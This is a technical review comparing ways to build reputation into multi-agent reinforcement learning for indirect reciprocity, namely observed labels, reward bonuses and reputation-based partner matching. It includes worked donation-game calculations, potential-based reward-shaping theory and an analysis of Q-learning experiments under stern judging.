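# Reputation in the reward, the state or the choice of partners: designs for indirect reciprocity among learning agents

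## Indirect reciprocity and the three places where reputation can enter

Indirect reciprocity lets people cooperate even if they may never meet again. When someone helps a person with a record of helping others, the helper's own record improves, and a third person becomes more likely to help the helper later. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* breaks the process into two steps: A observes that B helps C, and then A helps B. In direct reciprocity, B expects the favour back from C, so the two must meet again and remember each other. Indirect reciprocity needs only that news of people's conduct gets around. Online marketplaces with seller ratings depend on it, because most buyers and sellers deal with each other only once.

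The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity", and evolutionary theorists have worked on the idea since the 1980s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to build it into reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. They have put reputation in different parts of the model, and this placement changes what the agents have to learn.

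### Why a selfish player refuses a stranger

The usual model of indirect reciprocity is the donation game. Two players meet, one as a potential donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate, which costs the donor c and gives the recipient a benefit b, or defect, which changes neither player's payoff. Because b > c > 0, a group in which everybody cooperates ends up better off than one in which nobody does. But an individual donor saves c by defecting. If the two never meet again and nobody else learns what the donor did, cooperating brings the donor no later benefit to offset the cost.

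When both players decide at the same moment whether to help each other, the donation game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. These are one player's payoffs, with numbers for b = 5 and c = 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| Player defects | b = 5 | 0 |

In either column, defecting earns exactly c more than cooperating. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 0, though each would get 4 if both cooperated. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, in which a lone defector must earn the most, followed by mutual cooperators and then mutual defectors, and a lone cooperator must earn no more than a mutual defector. Steady cooperation must also earn more than taking turns exploiting each other.

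Many studies fix c at 1 and vary b, so b/c measures how much the recipient gains for each unit the helper gives up. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses b for the payoff to a lone defector in a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. There, b is between 1 and 2, mutual cooperators earn 1 each, and everyone else earns nothing. A b of 1.5 in that paper therefore can't be compared directly with a b/c of 5 in other studies.

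### From image scoring to stern judging

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how reputation could change the donor's payoff. Each player in their model has an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A strategy is a threshold k, and a player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Players with a very low k help everybody, those with a very high k help nobody, and those in between, the discriminators, help only players of good reputation. Among discriminators, helping raises the donor's score and so the chance of receiving b from somebody else. This gain can exceed the cost c only if players know one another's scores often enough relative to c/b.

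Nowak and Sigmund also reduced the score to two values, good for a player who helped when last asked and bad for one who refused. Much of the later work uses the same two labels.

Image scoring penalizes discriminators for refusing to help people with bad reputations, a flaw Nowak and Sigmund pointed out themselves. Suppose Ben has refused everyone who ever asked him for help. Ana, a discriminator, refuses him, as she must if a bad reputation is to have consequences, and her score drops. The next discriminator sees only that Ana refused somebody, so he refuses her and loses score as well. Ana could have protected her score by helping Ben, but then Ben would have benefited despite his record. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this dilemma the "Achilles heel" of image scoring.

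The remedy is to consider the reputation of the person Ana refused. A social norm is the rule that turns an action into the actor's new reputation. Image scoring is a first-order norm because the new reputation depends only on the action. Under a second-order norm, it also depends on the recipient's reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named one such norm stern judging. This norm makes a donor good for helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and bad for refusing a good recipient or helping a bad one. Ana therefore keeps her good reputation when she refuses Ben, and would lose it if she helped him.

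Since there are two actions and two possible reputations for the recipient, a second-order norm has to settle four cases. Four binary digits do it, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, which makes 16 possible norms. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, and Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the digits in the same order:

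| Norm | Refuses a bad recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Helps a good recipient | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1001 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1011 |
| Image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |

Some authors read the code as a binary number, so "norm 9" is stern judging and "norm 3" is image scoring. The two differ only in the columns about bad recipients, which caused Ana's problem. Shunning is even worse for her, because once she has met Ben she is judged bad whatever she does. Pacheco and colleagues attribute the appeal of stern judging to the absence of such traps. Under stern judging, every encounter offers one good move and one bad move, and a single good move is enough to restore a lost reputation.

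A norm can also depend on the donor's own previous reputation, which takes eight digits to specify and gives 256 possible norms. The "leading eight", a set of cooperative norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s, come from this larger family, though two of them, stern judging and simple standing, need only four digits. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* uses "social norm" to cover both the rule for judging people and the rule for how to treat them, while Anastassacos and Chiva Gil use the term only for the judging rule.

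*Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) treats the two reputations as labels that get their meaning only from how players use them. Under stern judging, swapping "good" and "bad" everywhere leaves the code at 1001. A population that helps only "bad" players, and stays "bad" by doing so, therefore cooperates as fully as a population of ordinary discriminators. Problems arise when half the players settle on one reading of the labels and half on the other.

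Universal defection is also stable. If everyone else always defects, a good reputation earns nothing, so the best reply is to defect as well. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore compare the game with reputation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Going for the stag is best if the other hunter does too, and going for the hare is best if not, so both outcomes are stable, though sharing the stag is much better. An effective norm can add a good stable outcome to a game that had only a bad one, but it does not give the players a way to reach it.

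### Copying winners and learning from one's own rewards

In evolutionary game theory, which produced these norms, players change their strategies by copying others. In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, everyone in a tribe plays everyone else once, and then each player adopts the strategy of a member of the tribe. Players are more likely to copy members who earned more, and a few strategies mutate at random. A strategy is stable if a population that uses it can keep out newcomers who play differently.

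A reinforcement-learning agent learns from its own rewards rather than by copying others. At each step it observes a state, which is whatever information the designer gives it, and chooses an action, here to cooperate or defect. It then receives a reward, which is a single number. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later reward counts for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later. If γ = 0, only reward from the present round counts.

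Q-learning is the method that comes up most often in this literature. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry is its running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. After each step it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that follows. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′ and is the best the agent expects from that state onward. The bracket is the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks at random so that it keeps testing actions that looked poor early on.

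Suppose an agent observes its own reputation as well as its partner's. It cooperates with a partner who gives nothing back, so r = −1. Its old estimate for cooperating was 0, and it now has a good reputation, a state in which its highest estimate is 2. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate for cooperating is 0.1 × (−1 + 1.8) = 0.08, slightly higher than before. With γ = 0.3, it is −0.04. To have learned the value of 2, the agent must already have met others who treat good players well, and met them often enough.

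A player who copies high earners avoids that difficulty, because it compares totals for a whole generation, and those totals already include whatever a good reputation earned. A learner loses c immediately and has to trace the return for itself. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain that a third party assesses the action, the assessment changes how future partners behave, and their behaviour then affects the agent's reward. They call the task of tracing this effect back to the action the influence attribution problem.

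Neither picture is entirely right. Zheng and colleagues object that people can copy winners only if they can see what others earn, and they usually see only what others do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, note that the replicator equations can describe both processes in continuous time, so the gap may be narrower than it looks. But they warn that even if a mechanism succeeds under reproduction or imitation, individuals may not be able to learn to cooperate from experience. For example, a proof that discriminators keep out defectors does not show that a group of Q-learners, all learning from scratch at the same time, will ever become discriminators.

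### Three placements

The designs compared in the rest of this report attach reputation to the reward, the state or the choice of partners.

In the observed reputation design, reputation is part of the state, so the agent sees its partner's label and perhaps its own. Partners still arrive at random, and the payoffs don't change. For example, a nurse on a new ward hears that tonight's colleague never covers for anyone. The nurse did not choose the colleague and earns the same wage either way, but can decide how much help to offer. A good reputation helps an agent here only if others act on it. Chiva Gil sees an advantage in not needing control over the agents' rewards, since the system only publishes reputations and agents may use or ignore them.

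With a reputation reward, an agent's own reputation, or a change in it, alters the number the agent learns from. A hotel receptionist whose bonus rises with guests' ratings is in this position. Li and colleagues use a weighted average:

reward = (1 − θ) × game payoff + θ × own reputation

They first rescale reputation to the same range as the payoffs. At θ = 0 the agent learns from the game payoffs alone, and at θ = 1 only its reputation counts. For any θ above 0, a good reputation raises the reward immediately, even if no other agent ever looks at it. Lin and colleagues object that such designs bypass the hard part, the long route from an action to its return. Li and colleagues' defence is that reputation stands in for the partners and opportunities that people of good standing tend to get later. That is reasonable as a description of human life, but it means the designer has built in a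 benefit that the agents would have to produce by their own behaviour under observed reputation.

Reputation-based matching changes who meets whom and leaves the reward unchanged. A restaurant with bad reviews loses customers because diners go elsewhere, even though nobody treats it unkindly. In a model, a fixed rule may pair agents by reputation, or the agents may accept and decline partners themselves. This can solve Ana's problem if declining to play does not count as defecting, because she can then avoid Ben without hurting her reputation, even under image scoring.

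Reputation can also enter a model in other places. Li and colleagues also let it set the exploration rate ε, so that an agent with a worse reputation than its neighbours can experiment more. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation determines how much an agent learns from its neighbours relative to its own experience. A model can also combine several uses of reputation. For example, a courier company could show customers each courier's rating, pay a bonus for high ratings, and send the best-rated couriers to the best-tipping customers. If the couriers then became more helpful, reputation would have promoted cooperation, but the company still would not know which of the three policies to keep.

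Published models raise the same difficulty. In the model of Li and colleagues, an agent's state consists only of its own previous action. The agents cannot learn to help the good and refuse the bad, because they cannot condition their choice on who is good. Discriminators therefore do not cause any cooperation that appears, and in the strict sense the model contains no indirect reciprocity. When a study reports that "reputation promotes cooperation", the effect may therefore come from what the agents could see, what the designer rewarded them for, or whom they got to play with. To find out which, an experimenter has to switch off one of these at a time and keep the norm, the payoffs and the learning algorithm the same.

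## The same game worked out with reputation in each place

The calculations below use b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99 to find what a selfish agent should do under each placement. In every round, each agent meets one partner, and both decide simultaneously whether to help. To test whether a pattern of behaviour can last, we assume everyone else follows it and check whether one agent gains by departing from it once. If an agent can't gain from a single departure in any state, it can't gain from a longer series of departures either.

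Geng and colleagues proved that much the same test works for learners. If every action in the pattern earns strictly more than its alternative, Q-learners that explore rarely and start near the pattern will settle on it. This does not guarantee that agents starting from scratch will find it.

### Seeing reputations

Start with a population of discriminators under stern judging, all of them in good standing. One agent considers defecting against a good partner, just once:

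| | This round | Next round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects once | 5 | −1 | 4 |

By defecting, the agent saves c = 1 and becomes bad. Its next partner sees the bad label and refuses to help, so the agent misses out on b = 5. It pays 1 to help that partner, as it would have done anyway, and this restores its good name. Cooperation therefore pays if

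γb > c

which here means 4.95 > 1. Any discount factor above 0.2 would do.

Over the whole future, the cooperator's discounted rewards sum to 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400 and the one-time defector's sum to 396.05. The difference of 3.95 is almost four times the cost of helping, but only about 1% of the totals that a Q-learner has to estimate.

With a bad partner, by contrast, refusing is better by 5.95, because helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 immediately and by another 4.95 through the damage to its reputation. Under stern judging, a discriminator therefore has a selfish reason both to help good partners and to refuse bad ones.

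If partners see the label only with probability q, and treat a stranger they know nothing about as good, a defector loses b only when the next partner happens to see. The condition becomes

γqb > c

and with these numbers reputation has to be visible in slightly more than one encounter in five. (Under stern judging a partner who unknowingly helps a bad agent becomes bad too, but in a large population this hardly affects the original defector.) Geng and colleagues derived the same inequality for image scoring, and γ > c/b for the leading eight when agents nearly always see reputations.

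Their image-scoring result depends on a restriction that stern judging doesn't need, though. Agents in that version always defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones. If they could also choose how to treat bad partners, the inequality that makes helping a good partner worthwhile would make helping a bad one just as worthwhile, since image scoring gives the same credit for both. Discriminators would gradually come to help everybody, and a bad label would no longer lead to being refused help.

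Universal defection remains an equilibrium at any discount factor, as in the stag hunt, and it is possible to work out how much company a stag hunter needs. Let a share p of the other agents be discriminators while the rest always defect. A good label is then useful only with a discriminator, and helping a good partner pays if

γpqb > c

With q = 1, a selfish agent does best to cooperate with partners who have good reputations if the share p exceeds 1/4.95, or about 20.2%, and to defect if it is lower.

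Anastassacos and colleagues found nearly the same threshold by experiment. At b/c = 5 and γ = 0.99, they placed fixed discriminators among Q-learners and saw a sudden shift to cooperation once the fixed agents made up 20% of the population. With two fixed discriminators in their population of ten, a learner meets a discriminator in two encounters out of nine, or 22%. With only one, it does so in 11% of encounters. The calculated threshold lies between these two percentages.

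### Leaving out the agent's own label

All of this assumes the agent can connect next round's loss with this round's defection. A one-step Q-learner can do so only through the value of the next state, so it can't make the connection if the state contains only the partner's reputation.

The next partner arrives at random, so the next state is equally likely to be "good partner" or "bad partner" whatever the agent has just done. The future term in the Q-learning update is then the same for both actions and drops out of the comparison. The partner's present action drops out as well, because it depends on the label the agent earned earlier. What remains, in every state, is

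Q(s, cooperate) − Q(s, defect) = −c

Suppose such an agent plays among discriminators in good standing and explores 10% of the time, picking at random between the two actions. While cooperation has the higher value in its table, it cooperates and is good in 95% of rounds, so its partners give it 4.75 on average. It earns 3.75 in a round in which it cooperates and 4.75 in a round in which it defects. Defection looks better by exactly 1, so the agent switches. It is then good in only 5% of rounds and earns −0.75 when it cooperates and 0.25 when it defects, so defection still looks better by exactly 1. The agent's average reward has fallen from 3.80 to 0.20, but its table does not link the fall to the switch. The lost benefit affects its rewards one round late, so it lowers the estimate of whichever action the agent takes next.

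Geng and colleagues obtain the same gap of −c for the one-shot donation game, which has only one observation and where the future term cancels for the same reason. A learner that cannot see its own label in a reputation game therefore faces the same problem as in a one-shot game.

The exact contents of the state therefore matter, and papers aren't always clear about them. Anastassacos and colleagues write that "states correspond to opponents' reputations", but their 16 action rules also depend on the agent's own reputation. If the Q-tables really held only the opponent's label, stable cooperation would be impossible under any norm, which would be enough to explain their finding that Q-learners mostly defect. The success of the fixed discriminators suggests that the tables held both labels, since a learner whose state omits its own reputation has no reason to respond to a threshold near 20%.

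Even without the label, an agent would detect the loss if it added up its actual rewards over several rounds before correcting an estimate, and it might also do so if it remembered its own recent actions. The −c result applies to learners that look one step ahead and observe only their partner.

Despite this result, simulations of such learners can still show cooperation. Geng and colleagues analysed two identical Q-learners in the one-shot donation game and found that they can stay near the point where their estimates of the two actions are equal, cooperating more often than not. This happens if their starting estimates are optimistic enough and the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.55 for b = 5 and c = 1. An agent often updates its estimate of the action it currently favours but rarely updates the other, so an outdated estimate of defection can persist for a long time, even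 though defection is always the better action. To attribute a level of cooperation to reputation, a study therefore needs a run without reputation that uses the same starting estimates and exploration rate.

### Paying for reputation

Now add a bonus β to the reward in every round that the agent ends in good standing. Helping a good partner costs c and earns β at once. The later benefit from discriminators is still there, so the condition becomes

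β + γpqb > c

If β is larger than c, the second term no longer matters. Cooperating with good partners is then best even at γ = 0, even when nobody can see reputations, and even when every other agent always defects. With β = 2, an agent surrounded by defectors earns −1 + 2 = 1 by helping one labelled good and 0 by refusing. Universal defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and cooperation can last without reciprocation.

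The norm now determines which actions earn the bonus. Under stern judging, the bonus produces agents that help the good and refuse the bad. They look just like discriminators, but they would behave the same way even if no one could see their own labels. Under image scoring, helping a bad partner also earns the bonus, so the same β produces agents that help everyone. An agent trained without the bonus could collect 5 a round from them indefinitely without ever helping.

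A smaller bonus can make cooperation much easier to reach without making it inevitable. With β = 0.5, universal defection is still an equilibrium, because helping a defector loses 0.5 overall. But the share of discriminators needed for cooperation to be more rewarding than defection falls from 20.2% to 10.1%.

When a designer makes the reward a weighted average of payoff and reputation, the weight on reputation, θ, decides which of these cases applies. Suppose a good label counts as 5 and a bad one as −1, the ends of the payoff range. A good label then adds 6θ more to the reward than a bad one, while helping, which reduces the payoff by 1, lowers the reward by 1 − θ. Any θ above 1/7 is therefore enough to make cooperating with good partners the best choice, regardless of what others do.

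### Which reward terms leave the game alone

Some additions to the reward don't change the game at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that a designer gives a single learner to speed it up, a practice known as reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

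F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same whatever Φ is. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result to several agents learning together. In that setting, shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

Their proof adds up the extra rewards along a sequence of states. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by γ, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. Every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

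For reputation, let Φ be 2 when the agent is good and 0 when it is bad. Among universal defectors, a good agent that helps a good partner receives −1 + 1.98 − 2 = −1.02, and one that refuses receives −2, so helping is ahead by 0.98. But the agent that helped starts the next round in good standing, so 2 is subtracted again, or 1.98 after discounting. This cancels the extra 1.98 it received for helping and leaves it behind by 1, the cost of helping.

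A bonus on the level of reputation is not offset by a later deduction, and no potential could produce it. Staying bad earns no bonus, so Φ(bad) must be 0. Staying good earns 2 every round, so (0.99 − 1) × Φ(good) = 2 and Φ(good) = −200. The bonus for moving from bad to good would then have to be 0.99 × (−200) = −198, but it is 2. Multiplying the payoff by reputation, as LR2 does, isn't potential-based either.

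Rewarding changes in reputation comes closer. If the extra reward is β times the change in label, with good as 1 and bad as 0, the net incentive to help a good partner among defectors is −c + β(1 − γ). For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, a β of 2 adds only 0.02, and helping is worthwhile only if β is above 100. For an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0), any β above 1 is enough.

Rewarding improvements in reputation without penalizing declines is worse. Among discriminators under stern judging, an agent that alternates between defecting and restoring its reputation earns 5 in one round and −1 + β in the next, while one that always cooperates earns 4 in each. Once β passes about 4, alternating earns more, so agents learn to defect every other round under a reward meant to encourage good conduct. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

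Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the converse also holds for several agents. Any shaping reward that is not potential-based may change the equilibria of some game. They also require the potential to be zero in the state that ends an episode. Otherwise, an agent that finishes in good standing keeps its last shaping reward as an ordinary bonus, because no later deduction cancels it.

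The converse is about what can happen in some game, so a reward term that fails the test need not change behaviour in the game at hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the larger set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. In the donation game, the level bonus of 0.5 fails the test, yet universal defection and discrimination both remain equilibria. Failing the test is a reason to work out the incentives, which is quick in a game this small.

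A potential-based reward preserves the equilibria but can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learners in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one, where the pair earn 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, but the agents then took the safe branch, because mismatching was never an equilibrium and the potential couldn't make it one.

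When agents instead received ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching, with neither deducted later, they learned to mismatch. Their total reward was 30, including the −10 from the game, while matching would have given them 20.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, had already explained why a harmless reward can have such effects. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this also holds with several learners. A potential on reputation is therefore equivalent to starting the agents with higher value estimates for good standing. In a game with one cooperative equilibrium and one of universal defection, those initial estimates may be enough to lead the agents to cooperate,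 and reciprocity can then sustain cooperation.

But the guarantee requires that the agent see whatever the potential depends on. If a one-step learner that can't see its own label is given the loan described above, it learns from the 1.98 it receives for becoming good, because that follows from its action. The repayment comes a round later and, like the lost benefit earlier, counts equally against both actions. The agent therefore learns that helping a good partner is better by 0.98, even among universal defectors, although the loan doesn't change the game's equilibria.

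### Changing who plays

Under reputation-based matching, a bad reputation can cost an agent games, so the incentive to cooperate depends on what a game is worth.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperators earn 3 each, a lone cooperator 0, a lone defector 4 and mutual defectors 1 each. Each agent picks a partner after seeing what everyone did last, and the agent picked can't refuse. Each agent therefore plays once as chooser and, on average, once more as the chosen partner, though cooperators get picked more often.

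A stripped-down version makes the incentive easy to see. Let every agent play one game per round, and let agents in good standing play a second. Cooperation keeps an agent in good standing, and defection costs it that standing for the next round. Suppose all the others cooperate with whomever they meet. By defecting, the agent earns 4 instead of 3 in each of its two games, a gain of 2. In the next round it misses one game worth 3. Cooperation pays if

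2(4 − 3) < 3γ

which holds for any γ above 2/3. At 0.99 the comparison is 2 against 2.97. Universal cooperation can then last without a single discriminator, because the matching rule does all the discriminating.

Subtracting 2.5 from every payoff gives mutual cooperators 0.5, a lone cooperator −2.5, a lone defector 1.5 and mutual defectors −1.5. The one-shot dilemma is unchanged, since defecting is still better by 1 whatever the partner does, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection by 2. But the missed game is now worth only 0.5, or 0.495 after discounting at γ = 0.99, and 2 is not less than 0.495. An agent that always defects earns 1.5 a round from its one game, while a cooperator earns 1 from two, so even very patient agents should defect. At the same γ, subtracting 1 would have been enough to favor defection, because the comparison would have been 2 against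 1.98.

Subtracting 2.5 from the payoff of each game matters because reputation decides how many games an agent plays. If every agent played once a round, the shift would lower every policy's total by the same amount. (A constant per round is potential-based, with the same Φ in every state.) Here an agent in good standing loses 2.5 twice a round and an agent in bad standing loses it once, so good reputation carries an extra penalty of 2.5 every round. A matching design whose reward code doesn't mention reputation can therefore still work like a reputation reward, and the size of that reward depends on where the modeller set the zero of the payoff scale. Zero is what an agent earns by not playing, which few people writing down a prisoner's dilemma payoff matrix have to think about.

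The shift also affects whether universal defection is an equilibrium. With the original payoffs, an agent among universal defectors can give up 1 by cooperating once and get a second game next round, worth 1, in which it defects like the rest. The second game is worth 0.99 after discounting, slightly less than the 1 given up, so universal defection is only just an equilibrium. Raising every payoff by 0.02 makes the discounted gain larger than the loss, and universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. When agents choose their own partners but ignore past conduct, cooperating brings no reward, so everyone may as well defect.

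Matching can also change the mix of partners without changing the number of games. In the donation game, one such rule pairs good agents with good and bad with bad, using image scoring to assign reputations. The good pool cooperates and the bad pool defects. An agent that defects saves 1, but to return to the good pool it must then cooperate with a defector, losing 1 and receiving nothing. It misses the benefit b = 5 that a good partner would have given it, so cooperating is better if γb > c. The totals are 400 and 396.05, the same as with observed reputation. Subtracting a constant from every payoff makes no difference here.

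Two designs with different mechanisms can therefore give an agent identical incentives, and we could not distinguish them from a graph of cooperation over time. Partner-selection experiments often combine the two. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi let agents see a partner's last action both when choosing and during play, so a defector can miss out on future games and also face retaliation in the games it still gets.

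| Placement | What changes | When helping a good partner pays | Universal defection | What an experimenter must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reputation | Information | γpqb > c | Always survives | Whether agents see their own label, how often others see it, and the starting estimates |
| Reputation reward (bonus β for good standing) | Payoffs | β + γpqb > c | Disappears if β > c | The size of β relative to c, whether anyone can see the labels, and the game payoff without the bonus |
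| Reputation-based matching, extra games for the good | Number of games | 2(4 − 3) < 3γ with payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 | Survives narrowly, and not if all payoffs rise by 0.02 | The payoff for not playing, the number of games per agent, and whether agents see labels during play |
| Reputation-based matching, good paired with good | Mix of partners | γb > c | Survives | Who is in each pool, and whether agents see labels during play |

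## Q-learners that observe reputation and still defect

At b/c = 5, a selfish agent that sees reputations should cooperate once about a fifth of the others are discriminators. But a group of learners that all start from scratch may not reach that share, and in experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, they mostly didn't.

### Ten learners under stern judging

The population was ten Q-learners, each with a public label of 1 or 0. Random pairs played the simultaneous donation game, and after each game a central observer relabelled both players by stern judging, making a mistake about one time in a thousand. An episode had 200 encounters and a run had 10,000 episodes. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.01 and an exploration rate of 0.1, which stayed constant because their partners' behaviour kept changing. The cost of donating was always 1 and the benefit was 2,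 5 or 10. Each setting had 20 runs, and the cooperation figures come from the average reward in the second half of training.

The same agents also played under "norm 0", which labels everyone bad whatever they do. This is a good control because it removes the information from reputations without changing the payoffs, the matching or the learning algorithm.

Stern judging produced about 40% cooperation at b/c = 10 but hardly more than norm 0 at b/c = 5. Of the 16 possible rules for reacting to one's own label and the partner's, every learner at b/c = 5 ended up defecting regardless of the labels.

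Evolutionary models predict far more cooperation than the Q-learners reach. For ten agents at b/c = 5, Anastassacos and colleagues quote a prediction of 75% cooperation in one place and 70% in another, based on the imitation model of Santos and colleagues. But this prediction and the Q-learning figure measure different things. The imitation model has only four strategies, and its calculations allow at most two in the population at a time. A new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. The prediction is a long-run average over endless takeovers, so a population that falls into defection always gets out eventually. The Q-learning figure is an average over 20 runs that start with untrained agents and stop at a fixed time. Some of the gap may therefore come from the starting point and the stopping time rather than from the difference between copying and learning.

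The 40% is also hard to interpret. It could mean that eight runs out of 20 ended in full cooperation, or that all of them ended in partial cooperation. The paper's written description of the chart refers to the percentage of outcomes that end in cooperation, which suggests the former. (The same description has stability analysis predicting no cooperation at b/c = 5. The main text has it predicting cooperation, and the main text is right, since γb > c holds even at b/c = 2.)

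### Why the learners settle on defection

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the defection to equilibrium selection, meaning that the learners end up in the bad one of the game's two stable outcomes. They cite *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), which studied learners that treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Such learners can settle on the worse outcome of a stag hunt, and making even one of them care about its partners' rewards can raise the chance of the better outcome.

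Anastassacos and colleagues point to two features of learning that favour the bad equilibrium. A learner doesn't consider that others may change, so defection looks better than it would if their future reactions counted. And everyone behaves erratically at first, so early experience is a poor guide to what partners will do later.

The second feature matters more than it may seem to, because some untrained agents will happen to favour partners with the bad label. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* calls agents that help only the bad "antidiscriminators". When an agent meets one of these, a good label costs it the benefit b. If a share p of its partners are discriminators and a share m are antidiscriminators, helping a good partner pays only if

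γb(p − m) > c

Agents that always help or always refuse don't affect this condition, since they treat both labels alike. In a group of untrained agents, p and m are about equal, so a good reputation is worth roughly nothing and defecting earns an extra 1 in every encounter. Discriminators need a lead of 20.2 percentage points at b/c = 5 but only 10.1 at b/c = 10. A smaller chance lead early in learning is therefore enough to tip the group into cooperation at b/c = 10, which fits the better result there.

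Once everyone defects, the labels become uninformative. Under stern judging, about half the defectors are labelled good at any moment, and each one's label depends only on the label of the partner it last refused.

### Adding agents that never learn

The first remedy was to replace some of the learners with fixed discriminators. Two fixed agents in ten were enough at b/c = 5, but one was not. The same proportion worked in populations of other sizes.

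In a typical run with two fixed discriminators, the average reward stayed near zero for about 400 episodes, then climbed to roughly 3.75 out of a possible 4 by about episode 550. All the learners became discriminators rather than antidiscriminators, because the fixed agents had determined which label was worth having.

This is the paper's best evidence that observed reputation can sustain cooperation without also being used in the reward or the choice of partners. The learners' rewards were still their game payoffs, and their partners still arrived at random. They learned to defect first and later switched to cooperating, so optimistic starting estimates can't explain the result. The longer training in these experiments (50,000 episodes) doesn't explain it either, because groups without fixed agents still defected. The fixed agents had no such effect under norm 0.

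Cooperation rose to almost 90%, which is about as high as it could go. With an exploration rate of 0.1, 95% of a group of only discriminators would have a good reputation at any time, and the cooperation rate would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The fixed agents raise this slightly if they don't explore.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply a fifth of the population. Anastassacos and colleagues think this is cheap if the agents are software bots in a virtual environment, but less realistic if they have to be physically present.

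### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

The second remedy changes the reward. After each encounter, the agent also plays an imagined game against a copy of itself, and it learns from a weighted average:

reward = (1 − w) × game payoff + w × payoff against a copy

Anastassacos and colleagues call this an introspective reward and write the weight as α, but they use α inconsistently. Their formula multiplies the game payoff by α, which would make α = 0 full introspection, while their text treats α = 1 as full introspection. The results agree with the text, since agents trained at α = 0 all defect, as they do with no introspection. The w above follows the text's convention. The paper gives the best value of α as 0.8 in one passage and 0.6 in another.

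At b/c = 5, introspection raised cooperation to at most 75%. With full introspection, cooperation was about 50%, because the agents no longer learned from the real game.

It is easy to see why caring about a copy might help. Compare always cooperating with always defecting. Cooperation costs (1 − w)c in the real game and earns w(b − c) against the copy, so it is better overall if

wb > c

With b = 5, any w above 0.2 is enough, and reputation doesn't appear in the condition. The same condition would apply to an agent that met its own type with probability w and a random partner otherwise. Anastassacos and colleagues likewise describe the weight as a form of assortative matching, in which similar types meet more often than they would by chance.

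Economists had already found a similar reward. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied how preferences evolve when nobody can see anyone else's. The preferences that last combine selfishness with a concern for what would be right if everyone did the same, and the weight on that concern depends on how assortative the matching is.

So the introspective experiments no longer test observed reputation alone. They also in effect change who meets whom, by pairing each agent with an imagined copy of itself. The agent's own label is the only one that enters the imagined game, so the copy presumably has the same label, as in the rule that pairs good with good.

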